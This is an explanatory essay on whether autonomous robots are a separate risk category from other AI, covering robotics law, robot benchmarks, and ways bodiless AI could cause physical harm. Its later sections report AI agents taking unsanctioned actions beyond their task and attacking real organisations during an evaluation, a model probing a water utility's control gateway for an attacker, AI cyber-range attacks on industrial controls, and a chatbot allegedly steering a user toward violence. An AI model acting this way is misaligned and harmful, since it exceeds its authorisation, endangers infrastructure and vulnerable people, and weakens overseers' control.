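# Are autonomous robots a separate risk category from other AI systems?

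## What is a robot, and what would make robots a separate risk category?

Autonomous robots are machines that act in the physical world without a person directing each action. Driverless cars are the most familiar kind, and *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists package delivery, security patrols and elder care among the jobs such machines can already do. Some robots now run on the same kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that writes text and operates web browsers. Some researchers and lawyers think AI with a body needs its own risk category, meaning a class of systems whose hazards, failures or remedies differ enough to justify separate assessment or rules. Others think the line between robots and software is fading, and that rules based on it will soon classify systems badly.

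### Bodies and autonomy

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts physically through motors or other actuators (devices that turn signals into movement or force). Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) gives two examples of machines that this kind of definition excludes: a laptop with a camera, which senses and computes but does not act physically, and a remote-controlled car with a camera, which senses and moves but only as a person decides.

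Calo treats all of this as a matter of degree. A surgeon steers the Da Vinci surgical robot, but the machine also processes what its sensors pick up and refines the surgeon's movements. "Acting" is also hard to define precisely, since a flashing screen can set off an epileptic fit. Calo's working rule is that a system acts to the extent that it changes its environment directly, and presenting information in readable form is not enough. He stretches this rule to cover an imagined room that projects a walking human figure, talks to visitors and orders takeaway food on credit, saying it would be arbitrary to deny that such a system acts.

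An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, usually through software tools. It may or may not have a body. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, including one from 1999 that expressly covers both agents with physical sensors and agents with software sensors. Recent agents are built on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

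Embodied AI, which companies often call "physical AI", perceives and acts on the physical world through a machine. Perlo and colleagues place it in the overlap between classical robots and AI agents, which has grown with vision-language-action models (foundation models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements). They acknowledge that the term is partly marketing, used to distinguish recent products from older robotics.

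The remaining term, autonomy, causes the most confusion. An autonomous system chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt a six-level scale from the car industry. At the lowest level, the system can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge of it) dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks alone but needs human input for critical decisions. One level below the top, it handles everything in certain circumstances, and a person keeps oversight for the rest. At the top, nobody oversees it. An uncrewed machine can be anywhere on this scale, because people may be operating it remotely.

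Five examples show how the two properties come apart.

| Example | Body? | What chooses the actions | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No | A person asks, and decides what to do with each answer | Low |
| Browsing agent | No | Software picks each click on the way to a goal that a person set | High within the task |
| Fixed factory arm | Yes | An engineer programmed the motions in advance | Low |
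| Remote-controlled drone | Yes | A pilot, moment by moment | Low |
| Driverless car | Yes | Software, within set conditions | High |

These placements are rough. A chatbot becomes a browsing agent when it is given control of a web browser, and a drone becomes more autonomous when its pilot only clicks on a map and it flies itself, which Calo notes was already possible for some military pilots in 2015. The factory arm is hard to place because nobody steers it, yet it chooses almost nothing. Still, there are systems with every combination of body and autonomy, so you can infer little about how much a system decides for itself from the fact that it has a body. The two can also change separately. New software can make a machine more autonomous without any change to its hardware, and a developer can connect an existing foundation model to a new body.

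A driverless car differs from a chatbot in both having a body and acting autonomously, so comparing the two can't show which difference accounts for the danger. A browsing agent is a better comparison for isolating the effect of the body, since it also acts autonomously, while a remote-controlled drone is better for isolating the effect of autonomy, since it also has a body.

### Calo's case for treating robots as exceptional

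The legal argument took much of its present shape in a 2015 exchange between two American law professors. In 1996, the judge Frank Easterbrook had told a conference on internet law that its subject was like "the law of the horse". He argued that a course collecting lawsuits about horse sales, veterinary care and kicks would miss the general principles that decide those cases. Calo, one of the two professors, wanted to show that robots were a better candidate for separate treatment than horses.

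Calo's test is moderate. A technology counts as exceptional when its spread requires systematic change in law or legal institutions to preserve or, if necessary, replace an existing balance of values. Railways arguably pass because they sped the adoption of negligence as a general measure of liability. Radio also passes because it led the United States to create a Federal Radio Commission in the 1920s. Calo then names three qualities of robots that he thinks will have effects on that scale.

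He calls one of them embodiment. Robots combine "the promiscuity of data with the capacity to do physical harm". By promiscuity he means that data and code spread easily and come from many people. The argument depends on two protections that American courts and legislators created early in the computer age. Courts limited liability for software failures, partly through the economic loss doctrine, which keeps many purely financial losses out of negligence suits. Congress shielded online platforms from liability for what their users say. Both protections made sense because only information was at stake, and hardly anyone thinks of suing Microsoft when Word destroys a manuscript. But the economic loss doctrine does not cover bodily injury, and courts have let claims go ahead where a software fault hurt someone. As code moves into machines that can injure people, the companies that write it lose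 these protections.

He uses "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody predicted, and prefers it to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine has intentions. Suppose an owner sends a robot to deliver a parcel and it injures a passer-by in a way no one had foreseen. A criminal court would ask what the owner intended or knew, a civil court would ask what the owner could have foreseen, and neither would find anyone to blame. The difficulty grows when several systems work together. Suppose a patient is harmed after a number of robots have helped to diagnose and treat her. Under an old rule of evidence, she could avoid having to prove negligence if she showed that one defendant had exclusive control, but she may be unable to show this.

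Social valence, the last of the three, is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were social beings. Calo repeats the story of an American soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled bomb-disposal robot. He also cites experiments in which people shared more of the blame for a failure with robots that looked more human. He argues that if people treat a machine as something between a person and a thing, courts may need a legal category between the two.

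From these qualities he derives possible reforms, including more liability without fault in criminal law and a federal robotics commission. His evidence for the commission is weaker than the rest. When Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration, the US Department of Transportation had to borrow engineers from NASA to investigate the cars' electronics. This shows that the regulator lacked software expertise, which a software agency would provide at least as well as a robot agency.

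### Balkin's reply

Objections came quickly. According to a 2015 University of Washington news item, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow could not think of a legal principle that would be useful for robots but not for computers, or for computers but not for robots. Jack Balkin gave a fuller answer in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He admired Calo's account but rejected the idea that a technology has "essential qualities" at all.

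Balkin argues that what seems essential about a thing depends on how people are using it at the time. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. He notes that computers have always had bodies, and a falling laptop can break a toe. Robots are new because code makes them respond to their surroundings. So harm of every kind, whether physical, emotional or financial, is "caused by programmability and interactivity". Physical injury stands out to American lawyers because earlier judges and legislators had already limited liability for other kinds of harm. Balkin attributes the special status of robots largely to that history.

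Balkin accepts that emergence is a real problem but denies that it is specific to robots. Several of Calo's own examples, such as automated share trading, have no body, and a market crash can be catastrophic without physically injuring anyone. Balkin adds a cause that Calo had underplayed. Modern software is built in layers by many authors and is continually updated over the network, so it can be unpredictable even if it doesn't learn. Social valence is not limited to robots either, since people respond to speech at least as readily as to movement. Balkin prefers to speak of a "substitution effect", in which people let a robot or an AI agent stand in for a human or an animal for some purposes, and withdraw that status when it suits them.

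Balkin therefore did not distinguish sharply between robots and AI agents. He wrote that nobody yet knew whether the boundary would blur or harden, but that he expected it to blur.

Balkin's objection to the word "essential" weakens Calo's argument less than it might seem to. Calo could drop the word and still argue that code able to injure people upsets legal arrangements made for code that could not. Balkin doesn't dispute this, but the two still disagree about where the boundary of the new category should run and whether having a body is a useful way to mark it.

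### A house that locks its doors

Balkin lists locking and unlocking gates among the things self-learning software can do, and a smart home is a fair test of both arguments. The software in such a home might monitor the rooms through cameras, set the heating, order the groceries and operate the door bolts. In the same week, it could order forty crates of milk by mistake, then misidentify a resident as an intruder and hold the doors shut while a fire starts in the kitchen.

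Calo's analysis works well for the fire. The house senses, computes and acts through a motor, so it meets his definition of a robot even though few people would call it one. Because the injury is physical, the economic loss doctrine does not protect the maker. In the case of the milk, the resident has lost only money and may have a much weaker negligence claim. Calo was probably right to predict that American law would treat the two events differently.

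The problem for him is that the dividing line splits a single product. One program made both mistakes, perhaps after one faulty update. Working out whether the lock maker, the software developer or the installer is responsible is no easier for the mistake with the milk than for the one with the bolt. A regulator with authority over "robots" would have to decide whether the house is one. Including it would bring in many ordinary appliances, while excluding it would leave the regulator without authority over a machine that trapped someone in a fire. Social valence doesn't settle the matter either, because if the resident trusted the house too much, a friendly voice is a likelier reason than the bolt.

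The kind of injury matters, as Calo says, and having a body is a poor way to define the category, as Balkin says. But the smart-home example favours Balkin, because a bolt moves only a few centimetres, weighs very little and needed a fire to hurt anyone. If the same error occurred in a car travelling at speed, the car's mass would be the hazard. The example therefore leaves open whether bodies matter more as they get heavier, faster and freer to move around.

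Three years later, Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, tried to move past this disagreement. He treats embodiment, emergence and social valence as matters of degree that vary independently. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has a body but nothing humanlike about it, while other systems may have a good deal of independence without a body. He uses these three qualities to place each system on a continuum from tool to person. Courts could then pick the closest familiar comparison, such as a tool, a corporation, a wild or domesticated animal, or a child, and the choice could change with the legal question.

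Cofone's final scheme leaves out embodiment. He points out that most civil-law countries, unlike the United States, do not treat physical and economic harm differently, so the legal importance of a body depends partly on the country. He suggests that if Congress taxed metal, being made of metal would affect a robot's taxes but would not show how the law in general should treat the robot. This is a good objection to Calo, whose argument relies heavily on American doctrine. Cofone is less convincing when he borrows Balkin's list, which includes gates, and calls the effects physical but the agent bodiless, because that is true only if the motor in the lock is not part of the agent.

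His scheme has a larger limitation, at least for anyone interested in risk. He acknowledges that a body may let a robot fly, drive fast or stop bullets, but sets these abilities aside because they do not define the rights and obligations robots should have. A safety engineer would start with those abilities. Liability law is mostly about who should pay after something has gone wrong, while a risk category is supposed to help people judge beforehand what could go wrong and how badly. A trait that is irrelevant to a lawsuit can therefore still determine how many people get hurt.

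### Four tests and three positions

The question of a separate category is easier to handle in parts. Four tests cover most of what people mean by it:

1. Do the hazards differ? Robots would pass if they could cause harms that other AI systems cannot, or could cause them far more readily.
2. Do failures unfold differently? An error might spread faster in a machine, leave less time to step in, or be harder to undo.
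3. Do safeguards fail to transfer? Training that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions may or may not work once the same model controls a gripper.
4. Are different rules or institutions needed? This is close to what Calo meant by exceptional.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Horses pose a different hazard from contracts because they kick, but Easterbrook's point was that ordinary law copes with both. Conversely, American courts in 2015 had different rules for physical and financial losses from software, although no one had first shown that the underlying failures were of different kinds. The test on safeguards arguably matters most in practice. If protections carried over reliably from software to machines, one method of assessment might work for both, even though a car, unlike a browser, can crush someone.

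Whether robots are a separate risk category also depends on whether a difference of degree is enough. Perlo and colleagues describe a difference of degree when they write that embodied systems can cause immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closer to a difference in kind when they define physical environments as places where changes persist and nobody can simply reset them. But a browsing agent can also make a lasting change, such as sending a payment that can't be recovered.

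Three broad positions recur in the debate. The first is that robots are a separate category, because putting code in charge of a body creates dangers and legal problems that other AI does not. The second, the amplifier view, is that a body only makes the general risks of AI more severe or more immediate, so remedies should begin with the AI. The third is that systems should be categorized by what they can do and where they operate, whether or not they are called robots.

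Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the most detailed version of that last view. They rate an agent's "efficacy", its power to affect its environment, from E.0 to E.5, based on how much it can change and whether its setting is simulated, mediated by people or physical. An agent that can only observe is rated E.0 in every setting. For any other agent, moving from a simulated to a physical setting raises the rating by two levels. A physical agent with a constrained set of actions is rated E.3, the same as an agent with intermediate impact whose outputs people must carry out. They place fully autonomous humanoids at E.5, along with controllers of critical infrastructure, which need not look like robots.

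They present the ratings as rough guides that need refinement, and the browsing agent is one example of why. They define a mediated setting as one where a person must turn the agent's output into a real effect, and a physical setting as one that involves tangible objects. An agent that transfers money by itself fits neither definition, so it has no obvious place in the scheme.

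## Is the technical divide between robots and software closing?

When Balkin predicted that the boundary between robots and AI agents would blur, he had little engineering evidence. There is now a good deal, and it supports his prediction more for some parts of a robot than for others. The software that decides what a robot should do increasingly comes from the same models that write code and browse the web, but the software that controls its balance and grip mostly doesn't.

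### Robots built in layers

For decades, engineers built a robot's software as a pipeline. *RACAS* (Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. Perception modules turn raw sensor readings into facts the task needs, such as the position of a box. Planning algorithms use those facts to choose what to do next. A control policy then turns that choice into commands for particular motors (in robotics, a "policy" is any rule or network that maps observations to actions). The engineers who understand a robot's joints and firmware rarely specialise in planning, so adapting the software to a new robot or task took expertise from both fields.

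*ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the components of this approach as highly optimised but rigid and specific to one domain. A program that stacks boxes in a warehouse, for example, is little use in a kitchen. When robots were built this way, the technical case for a separate category was easy to make, because a chatbot and a factory arm shared almost no software, and a flaw in one was no reason to suspect a flaw in the other.

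Developers have since narrowed the gap in two ways. Some retrain a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to output robot movements. Others leave the model and the robot unchanged and let the model operate the robot as a tool.

### Turning words into movements

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, extend the same method to motion. A command to a robot arm with a gripper might consist of seven numbers: three for how far the hand should move, three for how it should turn, and one for the gripper. The developers divide the range of each number into small steps, say 256, and give each step its own token. If a single command can move the hand up to five centimetres either way, each step is about 0.4 millimetres.

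They then fine-tune the model on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person at the controls. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", the model learns to output seven movement tokens instead of a sentence. Ordinary software converts the tokens back into numbers, the arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

Knowledge from the web can carry over into a robot's movement. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) reports that Google's RT-1 learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations and had a 97% success rate on more than 700 tasks from its training, but did worse on unfamiliar instructions. Its successor, RT-2, started from a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters and trained on web images and text alongside robot data. RT-2 could pick out an object to use as an improvised hammer, and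 it succeeded in 62% of unseen scenarios.

Producing tokens one at a time with a large network is slow, so many later designs split the work. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, keeps a vision-language model to interpret the scene and adds an "action expert", a separate part of the network that handles only movement. The expert uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several passes until they form a smooth sequence of commands. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues report that π0 was trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and outputs 50 commands a second.

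Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure AI, separates the parts further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that Helix's slow vision-language model passes a list of numbers summarising the scene and the goal to a fast network, which sends the robot 200 commands a second. Roboticists often call the slow part System 2 and the fast part System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for deliberate and quick thinking. Google's Gemini Robotics also pairs a vision-language model with a smaller action model.

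These designs complicate the claim that robots and chatbots now run on the same models. The part that interprets the scene is derived from the kind of model used in chatbots, but the part that moves the arm is a specialist network that produces no text. "World action models" differ even more from chatbots, because they are foundation models but not language models. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes them as building on video generators and predicting the next camera images together with the robot's next actions.

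### Robot-use agents

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) makes the boldest case for convergence, and its argument doesn't depend on VLAs. Isola argues that a general language model can use a robot as a tool, just as it can already use a calculator, a search engine or a whole computer. A model that does this is a robot-use agent.

His argument is mainly about how fast the ability would spread. Today most robot intelligence runs on the machine itself, in a model that engineers customise for that type of robot. Adding AI is therefore slow, and someone has to choose to do it. A model in the cloud would need no tuning to a particular body. Even a robot with no intelligence could gain some quickly, without new sensors, motors or chips, through a software update that lets the model read its sensors and command its actuators.

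Isola writes that dedicated systems still far outperform such robots, and he concedes that slow thinking, slow internet connections and lower reliability matter a great deal where safety is at stake. He suspects these limits can be overcome, but his only argument is recent progress. He also notes that hackers might exploit the internet connection.

The RACAS system, built by Ashley and colleagues, is a fairly direct test of whether one model can control many kinds of robot. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to a wheeled robot, an underwater vehicle and an experimental limb so new that it could not have been in the models' training data. For each robot, they changed only the text files describing the machine, its permitted actions and the task. The system processed camera images, chose one action such as "move forwards", then checked the new images before choosing again. It found or reached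 its target on all three machines, and model fees for the whole project came to less than $100.

The tasks were easy, however. All involved finding or approaching an object, with 5 to 30 runs per setting. The real wheeled robot averaged about 26 steps where 7 would have been enough, at one action every five to ten seconds. Ashley and colleagues expect that anyone deploying such robots for serious use would still need a custom system. Their result supports Isola's view that basic abilities can spread to unfamiliar machines, but it does not show how much those machines could then do.

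### Anthropic's tests on a robot dog

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of increasingly difficult robot tests. *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much Claude helped people. Eight Anthropic employees, none robotics experts, split at random into two teams of four. One team had Claude and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program, and finally with no person steering.

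The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other team completed six. It also took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot dog and getting data from the sensors, where the other team got so stuck that the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the dog to fetch autonomously. At one point the Claude team told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Anthropic acknowledges that two teams are a tiny sample. Its staff also use Claude every day, so working without it may have handicapped the other team more than it would have handicapped other people.

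The second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) removed the human teams. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, gave Claude Opus 4.7 its instructions, and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. But Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control to bring it back.

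The speed-up is impressive, but nearly all of it came from familiar programming work: finding the right connection, reading a data stream, and detecting a ball in a picture. None of the tasks required the model to control the robot's legs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that connecting to an off-the-shelf robot has become an ordinary coding job, but it provides little evidence about movement.

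### Where the models struggled

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models from several companies could move a range of robot bodies, mostly simulated, with varying amounts of help. At the lowest level, a model set the forces in the joints itself. In other setups, it wrote a controller program, trained a controller by trial and error, or steered a pretrained policy that controlled the joints.

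Results depended on the level of control as much as on the model. No model got the simulated humanoid, which has 29 joints, up off the floor. On kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, language models that directly controlled the hand of a fixed arm succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts. Pairing them with a vision-language-action model (VLA) raised success far above that. Yet on familiar tasks every pairing did worse than the VLA alone, because the language models kept overriding its good suggestions. The pairings were more useful on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone, where the strongest language model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a significant share. That comparison used only 36 trials per model.

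Much of the models' trouble was with perception rather than movement. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could select a point on the camera image with a cursor and get the distance to it. On a real robot dog, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged a rubbish bin as safely to the left, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it along with one leg. No model completed a lap of the office corridors.

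Tsui and colleagues, three independent researchers, got a seemingly contradictory result when they ran an unmodified coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated robot arms. Without any robot training, it solved 84.9% of the tasks in a larger LIBERO set, and 85.7% and 96% on two other benchmarks. But the simulator gave their agent the exact positions of objects, and the agent could rewrite its program and try again, sometimes more than twenty times. The models in the Anthropic study had to work from images. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but together with the cursor result they suggest that a good part of the 5.5% ceiling came from the models not knowing precisely where objects were.

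Even with exact positions, the agent never managed to insert a peg into a hole, because it couldn't line the two up precisely enough with separate commands.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* tested how well AI models could write software for a small drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, divided the job into five sub-tasks: build a 3D map from video, locate the drone on it, plan and fly a route, spot the person, and keep them in view. Andon compared the software each model wrote for each sub-task with software its own staff had written using coding agents. It tested 15 models and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark, which lowers the risk that Anthropic trained its models for the test.

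The best model, Claude Fable 5, beat the staff baseline on everything except the 3D map, where it reached a little under half the baseline score. Those scores come from its best runs, and on average it matched the baseline on only three of the five sub-tasks. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline software did, but it also flew into a wall that its faulty map showed as a doorway. The drone flew slowly in a single office with few people around, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform in crowds or outdoors.

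### GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within weeks several groups had connected it to robots. Zhang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. Their benchmark, RoboDojo, has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each. Astra used camera images to choose where each hand should go next, and simple software with no learning in it calculated the joint movements.

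Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts. The best of the 40 publicly listed policies, all of which had learned from robot data, reached 19.34%. GPT-5.5 reached 0.88% in exactly the same set-up as Astra. These success rates show the unusual pattern behind the average.

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
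| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra tends to outperform the trained policies on tasks that are hard to understand and to underperform them on tasks that require precise execution. For example, it once knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. The ranking also somewhat overstates Astra's relative ability, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the trained policies did not. Zhang and colleagues used simulation partly because unsafe actions had damaged equipment in their tests on real robots.

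Results in other studies were similarly uneven. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra was competitive with trained policies overall across five benchmarks and 164 tasks, but fell far behind them on RoboCasa GR1, a set of household tasks for a humanoid. Astra did better with a different simulated humanoid in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), completing 111 of 126 attempts at tasks such as bending to pick something up. It had recorded demonstrations of these tasks to draw on.

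### The case against convergence

Speed is the most persistent obstacle. Berman and colleagues put the rate needed to keep a legged robot upright at about 83 joint commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Language models with reasoning switched off managed 0.2 to 0.4 a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. At that rate, the robot would miss some 200 to 400 corrections between commands and would fall long before the next command arrived.

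If a pretrained walking policy controls the legs, the model only has to steer. A model turn that includes an image often takes 5 to 15 seconds, so a robot walking at one metre per second would cover 5 to 15 metres between images. It would have to walk in short bursts and stop while the model processes each image, and it would still need a faster system to react if a person stepped in front of it.

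Many benchmark scores don't account for the time a model spends thinking. In their tests of balance and walking, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model was thinking, to find out what models could do if they were faster. The Galbot Team (2026) did the same in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Their simulated robot moved for 30 seconds, which required 250 calls to Astra averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. None of Astra's five attempts at the obstacle course reached the goal.

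A model can get around the delay by writing a program that runs at full speed without waiting for the model, as Fable 5 did for the drone. Several models in the Anthropic study kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds with controllers they wrote in Python. But a program written in advance can respond only to what its author anticipated. If something unexpected happens, the robot must either wait for the model or continue without its input.

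Fine control may be a separate problem. Tsui and colleagues attribute the failed peg insertions to a mismatch between reasoning that takes seconds and corrections that take milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about Astra and can't tell whether it lacks a feel for contact and force, sees too poorly, or has too clumsy an interface. If the interface is the cause, better engineering could fix the problem without changing the model.

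Robot data are also scarce, because physical experience, such as gripping a wet glass, can't be downloaded. Tsui and colleagues estimate that there is four to five orders of magnitude less robot training data than online text. This scarcity helps make robot models brittle. Fan and colleagues cite results in which the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, fell from 97% on the standard LIBERO tasks to 12.8% when testers changed the tasks and the positions of objects. Scarcity holds back specialised robot models, but it also gives developers a strong reason to borrow as much as they can from models trained on web data.

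The last obstacle is that the largest models are too big to run on a robot's own computer, so they need a network connection and every call costs money. Fan and colleagues cite one system that costs $8 to $22 per attempt at a task. They tried to reduce the problem by training Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, to control robots by writing code. It learned from examples that Astra had generated and then from trial and error in simulation, the same method that developers use to train coding agents. Its success rate on LIBERO tasks outside the training set rose from zero to 73.8%.

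So the training methods are converging too. The small model's skill also carried over to some new settings. It reached 83.3% on another simulated benchmark, SimplerEnv WidowX, without training on it, and it completed tasks on a physical robot after adapting only in simulation. But it scored 0.8% on RoboDojo, where the robot has two arms and unfamiliar joints. It also relied on two separate vision models to find and outline objects, which look rather like a newer version of the old perception module.

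### Which layers have merged

The Galbot Team's experiments show that whether a robot needs a specialist model for movement depends on the task. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts. When π0.5 proposed movements that Astra could accept or replace, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50, and π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movement steps. On RoboLab, a simpler benchmark with one arm, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 with π0.5, while π0.5 alone succeeded in only 18. A robot may no longer need a specialist model to pick up a mug and set it down, but it still benefits from one when folding clothes or stacking a tower with two arms.

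| Layer | What does the work in late 2026 | Merged with software AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding instructions and choosing steps | General language models | Largely |
| Connecting hardware and writing robot programs | Coding agents | Largely, for common machines |
| Interpreting the scene | General models, often with extra tools for distance and position | Partly |
| Slow, simple arm movements | General models or VLAs | Partly, and changing quickly |
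| Balance, finger contact and fast corrections | Specialised controllers | No |

The "largely" in the top rows depends partly on ready-made functions that people designed for the models. When *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models that control robots by writing code, success fell as researchers removed those functions. Some of a general model's apparent skill is therefore still the work of robotics engineers. Those tests came out in March 2026, before Astra, and the jump from 0.88% to 22.48% on RoboDojo is a reason not to treat the lower rows as permanent.

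The merged layers matter to whether robots are a separate risk category because mistakes there aren't specific to robots. A robot dog headed towards a glass door because a model misread an image, and a model can misread an image just as easily while operating a browser. A fall caused by a late balance correction has no counterpart in software. If Isola is right, the mix of shared and robot-specific mistakes could change after a robot leaves the factory, since an update could put a general model in charge of a robot whose makers never planned for one. A classification made when the robot was built would then be out of date, even though its body hadn't changed.

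## Can AI without a body cause physical harm?

An AI system without a body can still have physical effects if it can act through networked equipment such as pumps and power lines, through people it persuades, pays or deceives, or through businesses that make and ship things to order. If any of these routes let software injure people as readily as a robot could, physical danger alone would be a poor reason to put robots in a separate category.

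The evidence from 2025 and 2026 includes one real break-in in which an AI model tried and failed to get into industrial controls. It also includes deaths that families have blamed on AI in court, which involved conversation but no machinery.

### Networked equipment

Power stations, waterworks and factories depend on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Connected cars and smart door locks work in a similar way on a smaller scale. To do damage from outside, an AI would usually have to enter an organisation's office network, find and cross the link to the control systems, and know which commands would cause harm. Security staff may notice the intruder, engineers can keep the two networks apart, and operators can often switch to manual control. But if an organisation has put an AI agent in charge of the equipment, the agent already has access, and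 an ordinary mistake could cause harm.

The clearest real attempt was in January 2026, at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unknown attacker, who was also breaking into several Mexican government organisations, used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the intrusion from more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

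The attacker had asked Claude to survey the utility's office network, and showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. Claude recognised one server as a gateway to the control systems, rated it a valuable target and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

Dragos concludes that the AI contributed speed and awareness, since the techniques were already well known. The model identified the gateway within hours, which usually takes a human intruder much longer, and the attacker didn't need to know what to look for. Dragos also says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The company sells industrial security and has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes this statement more credible.

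The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied what models can do after they get inside a network. It has them carry out practice attacks on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026.

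With only ten attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The simulated networks were also small, the model started with access to them, and there were no defenders to notice it or shut it out. Still, an earlier version of the same model had failed on Cooling Tower, and AISI rightly cautioned at the time that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

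A person directed the attack in Monterrey, and AISI set the goal on the cyber ranges. But in 2026, agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI went further than anyone asked and reached outside systems without authorization. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during a cyber evaluation, and confirmed attacks on real people and organizations. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm. The incidents still matter for physical safety because they cast doubt on one of the more obvious safeguards, keeping an agent away from equipment it isn't authorized to use.

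### Persuasion and the Gemini lawsuit

An AI needs only a person's attention and trust to act through them, not access to machinery. The person can refuse, and relatives or the police may step in if they find out. Company staff who review worrying conversations may also step in.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, talked to a voice version of Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 his father sued Google for wrongful death and product liability. As O'Brien reported in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (2026), the suit alleges that Gavalas came to see Gemini as his wife and believe it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami International Airport. The suit also alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" there.

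Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports the suit's allegation that on 29 September 2025 Gavalas, armed with knives, went to a storage area near the airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. He had allegedly been told to leave no witnesses. No truck came. The suit alleges that the chatbot gave him more assignments over the next few days and that he tried to carry them out. He died by suicide in early October.

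Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint alleges that his account set off 38 flags for sensitive content and that nobody intervened. As of April 2026, Google had not filed an answer and no court had tested any of these claims.

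O'Brien also describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT intensified a man's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother, whom he killed in 2025. If the allegations in either case are true, AI without a body has already contributed to deaths, without any break-in. In these accounts, the alleged conduct looks more like that of a faulty product feeding a vulnerable user's delusions than that of an AI pursuing a workable plan of its own.

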